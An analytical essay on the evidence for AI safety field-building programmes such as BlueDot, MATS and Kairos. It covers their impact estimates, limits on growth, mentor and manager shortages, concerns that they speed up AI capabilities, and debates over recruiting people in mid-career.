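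An earlier survey by the same funder had similar limits. Only people the funder invited could take part, and 217 did so in late 2020. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, describes the results as primarily data about success stories. They include almost nothing about people who encountered the ideas and didn't pursue them, so they cannot settle the complaint that some student groups put thoughtful people off. They also don't show how many students a group has to reach for each one whose career it changes.

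The 2020 results suggest that the benefits were very uneven. University groups received 65 to 75 percent of the credit that respondents gave to groups of all kinds, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40 to 55 percent. On one measure, conversations and other direct contact with particular people accounted for about 30 percent of all reported impact, compared with 10 percent for groups and discussion platforms. Good groups help arrange such contact, so the two effects are hard to separate. Most of these effects date from 2015 to 2018, before AI safety groups had split off from effective altruism groups.

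Kairos, which supports student groups and runs a part-time research programme called SPAR, has newer figures. In 2026 it used an AI agent to search for past participants in full-time AI safety roles, checked each result by hand, and found around 80 at organisations it considered central to the field. Kairos believes a large fraction of them are there mainly because of its work. One reason is that many had encountered no other AI safety programme. That is better evidence of Kairos's influence than a job title alone, but Kairos did not say how many participants it had searched for, so the share who took such roles can't be calculated. SPAR alone expected to take more than 500 people in its latest round.

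### Is BlueDot worth nearly 100 careers?

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, gives the boldest public estimate for any of these programmes, using BlueDot to illustrate the multiplier argument. BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom had full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of those people about 10 percent more likely to join the field, then by the guide's calculation BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

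The 10 percent is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it. With an effect of 2 percent, the same multiplication gives 20 careers, and with 20 percent it gives 200. (Strictly, if a course makes people 20 percent more likely to join and 1,000 do, then 1,000 ÷ 1.2, or 833, would have joined anyway, so the gain is 167.)

BlueDot's 2022 study counted 20 people as redirected, or 16 percent of the 123 alumni in the field, so a guess of 10 percent seems plausible. But 18 of the 123 were already working in AI safety before the course began, so the course did not recruit them. If the same proportion holds among the 1,000, about 150 should be excluded, which lowers the estimate from 100 careers to 85.

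80,000 Hours acknowledges in a note that some alumni will take safety jobs later, that others will leave the field, and that volunteers and other facilitators deserve part of the credit. It still considers 100 a reasonable approximation. It does field-building itself and wants readers to take it up, so it has an interest in a high number.

Even the low estimate of 20 careers would be a good result. BlueDot had seven employees at the time of the estimate (it now has 20), so that is nearly three careers per employee after only a few years' work. This assumes that the alumni are about as good at direct work as the staff would have been, and that they aren't simply taking jobs from equally good candidates. Changing the 10 percent doesn't test either assumption.

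### What a comparison group could add

Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed people attending an effective altruism conference in Australia, shortly before the event in September 2023 and again six months later. They also asked the same questions of people in the movement who did not attend. Before the conference, attendees already had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees, and had applied for related jobs more recently. Someone who surveyed only the attendees, and only afterwards, might have credited the conference with these friendships and job applications.

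After six months, neither group had changed much. The only significant difference was in donations, which Fodor and Tidmarsh attributed to how they had worded the question. Yet attendees usually report substantial benefits when organisers ask them directly.

The study had only 78 participants. A reader commenting on *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, the version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that a study of that size had about a 23 percent chance of detecting a small effect and would need around 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance. So the conference may well have had an effect that the study missed. The study cost about 4,000 Australian dollars and took about 100 hours of work, which suggests that larger training programmes could afford a better one.

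Thomas-Walters recommends following up applicants who only just missed a place. Application scores are imprecise, so people just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally able and keen. If many more of those just above it are working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme is the likely reason. Much of the information is public on LinkedIn, but programmes would have to settle the privacy questions, and most would need to pool their data to have a large enough sample.

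Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, objected that the method looks at the wrong participants. They said the best three people in a class of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and no rejected applicants are like them. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. This is probably true of getting a job, but less clearly true of founding an organisation. Hobbhahn had a grant for safety research before he joined MATS and might well have stayed in the field without the fellowship, but he credits it with Apollo's founding.

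Kidd argued against choosing some MATS fellows by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and want to pick the people they work with, and because he thinks there may be too few years left before AGI to use a cohort for an experiment. Neither objection applies to looking up past applicants. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and that MATS was preparing a new analysis of its own. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

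## More applicants than places: the limits on growth, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 AI safety organisations were turning away people they thought could do the work. Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo Research after his MATS fellowship, believed that the applicants in its first hiring round could have staffed a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had twice as many suitable candidates as openings, counting only people who could contribute within a month of starting, and 20 times as many if it included those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. These were his impressions, and he had an interest in the conclusion because he was urging funders to back more organisations like his own.

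Rejected candidates could apply for a grant and do research alone, but Hobbhahn thought few people with families or established careers would take that risk. He proposed that funders give small groups $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year of research. He argued that the field would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because many of their members would otherwise have had no safety work. Some people objected that the real shortage was of mentors. Hobbhahn replied that researchers learn to mentor by doing it, and that more organisations would give them the chance.

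That year Kidd, on behalf of MATS, answered critics who complained that programmes like his trained more people than the field could employ, supplied researchers to capabilities teams, and filled the field with beginners who deferred to their mentors. On jobs, he pointed out that three alumni had already started teams or organisations that hired others, including Apollo. He expected public interest in AI to bring in more employers and funders. He also counted alumni who went back to academia or industry as successes if they did more safety-relevant work or gained skills for a later safety job. This definition of success is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as a job shortage.

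Most fellows seem to have found work. MATS now says 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in alignment, transparency and security. But that figure covers only people who got in, and many of those Hobbhahn worried about had been unable to get into MATS or similar programmes.

To discourage deference, MATS had fellows write a research plan that named the threat they were working on and explained how their project would help. It put fellows with different mentors together in housing and discussion groups, and told them to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' views. Several fellows changed mentors during the programme when their interests diverged. These are sensible precautions, but Kidd gave no measure of whether they worked.

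### Do the programmes speed up AI?

The complaint about capabilities research is more serious, because a programme that trained enough people for it could make a catastrophe more likely. Kidd replied that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway. The median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10 percent were undergraduates. MATS paid much less than an industry internship and required background knowledge of AI safety, which put off people who just wanted a job in AI. Kidd judged that one more median fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy discoveries left and much capabilities work had little effect on the risks.

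The dispute resumed in 2026, when Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She argued that many people taking research and policy jobs would do more good by recruiting and training others. One reader asked how many of those recruits would end up speeding up AI, and another answered with made-up numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sent 500 people into each field, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. This second reader thought an even split was very pessimistic.

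This is an improvement only if the ratio matters more than the absolute pace of AI progress. Suppose dangerous AI is 50,000 researcher-years of capabilities work away. Without the programme, that work takes five years, and the 1,000 safety researchers do 5,000 researcher-years of work in that time. With 500 more people on each side, it takes about 4.8 years, and the 1,500 safety researchers do about 7,100. If the outcome depends on how much safety research gets done in time, the programme has helped a great deal. But some work, such as negotiating a treaty, takes time however many people do it, and the programme leaves nearly three months less for it.

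The example also treats all safety research as equally useful. Another commenter objected that much of it makes current systems more reliable, which helps companies deploy them and build the next ones, but doesn't show how to keep far more capable systems safe. Someone who accepts this would count some of the 500 safety recruits on the other side of the ratio.

Someone writing for MATS said in the same discussion that its long-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. That is much less favorable than the 2024 alumni survey, in which only one of 72 respondents worked on capabilities. It is still a good result by Kidd's estimate of the relative value of the two groups. MATS would do harm overall only if one capabilities researcher did more damage than eight safety researchers could offset.

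One commenter extended the charge to the AI companies themselves, arguing that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to get people to take existential risk seriously. If field-builders count these companies as their work, the commenter thought, field-building has probably had a strongly negative effect so far. Others replied that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits broadly too, including a community that had thought about the dangers for years before most people noticed them. Bergal doubted that the companies had brought powerful AI forward enough for the lost time to matter much. She thought that without the movement, the world would be facing the same risks but would understand them less.

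The disagreement depends on how much later others would have built similar systems, which nobody can check. It also has only limited relevance to student groups, courses and fellowships, since all three companies existed before MATS took its first fellows. Bergal expects any further acceleration from recruitment to be much smaller, because so much money and interest is now going into AI for other reasons.

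### Rapid growth in applications

In winter 2023–24, MATS chose 63 fellows from 429 applicants and matched them with 20 mentors. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places with about 100 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes this as the organisation's largest programme to date. Applications grew fivefold between the two programmes while places nearly doubled, so the share of applicants accepted fell from 15 percent to about 5 percent.

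Kidd described the same pattern in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Applications to become a fellow were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications to become a mentor by 2.2, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 1.25. After three years at those rates, there would be nearly six times as many fellow applications but only about twice as many working researchers.

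Mentors may not be the limiting factor at MATS itself. In winter 2023–24 MATS was also short of money. Its mentors wanted more fellows than it could pay for, and it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more. But 95 percent of mentors also said that another fellow would slow their own projects. Many more people have since offered to mentor. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent of those who applied for winter 2026, so the shortage is of mentors who meet its standard.

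To handle the number of applicants, MATS centralised its selection in summer 2026. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then graded the rest against written criteria. For empirical research, half of the score came from research skills, 35 percent from technical execution (mainly machine learning and software engineering) and 15 percent from soft skills. MATS also marked down research experience far from the projects applicants had chosen. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

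Kidd and a critic who had judged grant applications for the Long-Term Future Fund disagree about whether this growth has lowered the quality of fellows. Kidd had written that programmes could simply keep their standards high. The critic answered that a field with money and prestige attracts people who learn to look like good candidates, which makes every signal of quality less reliable. The critic thought that the typical MATS fellow had become worse with each recent cohort, and that half of the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human existence.

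Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved, and pointed out that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025. The falling acceptance rate gives his view little support, because the critic's theory also predicts many more applicants.

Kidd and the critic were partly talking about different qualities, though. Kidd agreed that more mentors now look mainly for people who can do machine-learning research, and said that MATS's workshops on AI strategy had drawn little interest. He thought this focus on experiments was good. The critic cared little about additional machine-learning skill and much more about whether fellows understood the problem. The 2026 scoring formula has no separate term for that understanding, so applicants could score steadily higher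 over time while understanding the problem less well.

Funders have kept paying for growth. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, which supports MATS, BlueDot and many student groups, gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and now has 11 staff. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million and plans to go from 20 employees to 50 within a year. In *Startup studio*, BlueDot put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000 and argued that it needed to reach 100,000 by 2030. At Kidd's growth rate of 1.25 times a year, that fiftyfold increase would take more than 17 years.

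### Managers, founders and generalists

Adding more research trainees does not help much if nobody can manage them. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, that fellowships will train about 2,000 people for AI safety research in 2026 and only about 300 for other work. Organisations also need people to manage staff, run programmes, raise money and talk to governments. Field-builders call people who can do several of these jobs generalists.

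80,000 Hours found that the field has many people early in their careers but few seasoned managers, so experienced researchers sometimes have to manage. Thousands of people applied for a policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Most fellows from Kairos's programme for student organisers have gone into research, even though their experience suited them to field-building.

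Some of this follows from what the pipeline teaches, since a student who spends a term reading about alignment and a summer on experiments will naturally look for a research job. Kidd adds that research carries more status than building organisations, and that people drawn to AI risk tend to be cautious and theoretical, which is a poor match for starting a company. He wants careers advisers and funders to encourage people much more actively to found organisations. He heads an organisation that trains people, so he has an interest in that advice, as he acknowledged.

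The critic of MATS's standards agreed that the field needed more organisations but feared that young founders without a good understanding of the risks might end up selling AI companies training environments for new models. Kidd knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety community that did this, compared with roughly 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more start-ups would enter it.

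The evidence for these shortages is mostly testimony from employers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviewed work published on the subject by late April and found large gaps and many outdated or unreliable sources. Openings for generalists can attract many applicants, and one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. 80,000 Hours explains that usually only a small fraction of applicants have what an employer wants, and that those few get several offers. An employer can therefore have hundreds of applicants and still struggle to fill a senior post.

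### Recruiting people in mid-career

People who have already managed staff or run an office seem an obvious answer. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that they could learn enough about AI safety from a week's reading and a weekend workshop. They also have a work record, so recruiters can identify and approach them instead of waiting for applications. Most fellowships suit them badly because they would have to leave a job, take a large pay cut and spend three months on something that might lead nowhere.

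The proposal is modelled on an event called Praxis. Its organisers used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade and invited them, with no application process, to two days of talks and discussions. Afterwards they helped interested debaters apply for positions. A grant could then cover the move into the field. BlueDot Impact already offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave a job to do this.

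One reader doubted that such a short course could do more than spark an interest, and thought some of the obstacles usefully filtered out uncommitted people. The reader also wondered whether brilliant debaters would just argue very persuasively for the wrong strategy. A basic understanding might be enough for an operations manager to start with, but someone setting an organisation's strategy would need to know much more.

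Experienced people who do apply often have a hard time getting hired. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others found that employers asked which events they had attended or used the AI safety community's vocabulary, but familiarity with these is a poor test of whether someone can manage people. Employers have reason to be cautious, because some candidates with impressive CVs did badly in work trials. But they should also consider the harm of leaving a post empty for months, since people in the field say they have very little time.

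These difficulties fit a wider criticism of the field as closed to outsiders. In late 2025 the news site Transformer published Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which argued that researchers had left academia's slow institutions and built their own system for training, funding and publishing. Newcomers can now learn the subject, find money and post their results without leaving a small community in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. An independent researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to take on somebody he already knew than to vet a stranger. (Coefficient Giving, which funds much of this system, is also Transformer's main funder.)

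Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers in natural language processing, the academic field that studies how computers handle language, complained that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering known methods because they did not engage with academic venues. A mentor who knew the older literature could have warned them, which is a reason to want more established researchers even if students learn quickly.

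The field's defenders have a good reason to publish quickly. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works badly, and some overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. The field is also far from fully separate from academia, since MATS counts more than 215 research publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations. These show that other researchers use the work, though many of them may belong to the same community.

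Recruiters could have reached more academics earlier. In 2023 only about 10 percent of MATS fellows were postdocs, and Kidd wanted more. He said MATS's advertising relied on others in the field to approach senior researchers, and they did not seem to be doing so. Bergal would now like to see, among other projects, Bay Area programmes for mid-career professionals and introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics.

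### Will newcomers still be useful?

Advances in AI have raised a new objection to recruiting beginners. In the discussion of Bergal's essay, one commenter guessed that about half of the newcomers entering the field over the following year would never catch up with the best AI systems at research, because the systems would improve faster than they could learn. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, and would already give lower priority to the early stages of the pipeline, where people need the most time.

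The first reply was that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research, and that they mostly help by explaining the risks to others and working out what companies and governments could do. Its second point was that even in research, capable newcomers can be useful without five years of experience, because they use AI systems to fill gaps in their knowledge.

The sceptic agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communications. But beginners who cannot contribute to research will find it harder to get mentors and collaborators, which could hold them back in other work too. And if a newcomer's job is to manage AI agents without knowing much about safety, another agent may soon be able to do it.

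Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most recruitment still looks worthwhile even if powerful AI arrives very soon. She thought the objection partly applied to programmes aimed at high-school students, though another commenter knew of some who had contributed within a year. These cases show that training can be quick, but not that the same work will still need a person a year from now, which the sceptic doubts.

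One commenter expected Anthropic employees to donate much more to AI safety soon, which would make good people and projects scarcer relative to funding. Kidd has suggested that as AI takes over more of the work of running experiments, mentors may again look for fellows who understand the wider strategic problem, the kind of recruit his critic says MATS has been losing. If so, the 2026 balance of about 2,000 research fellows to 300 others would look like a mistake, even to people who disagree about how soon AI will outpace human researchers.
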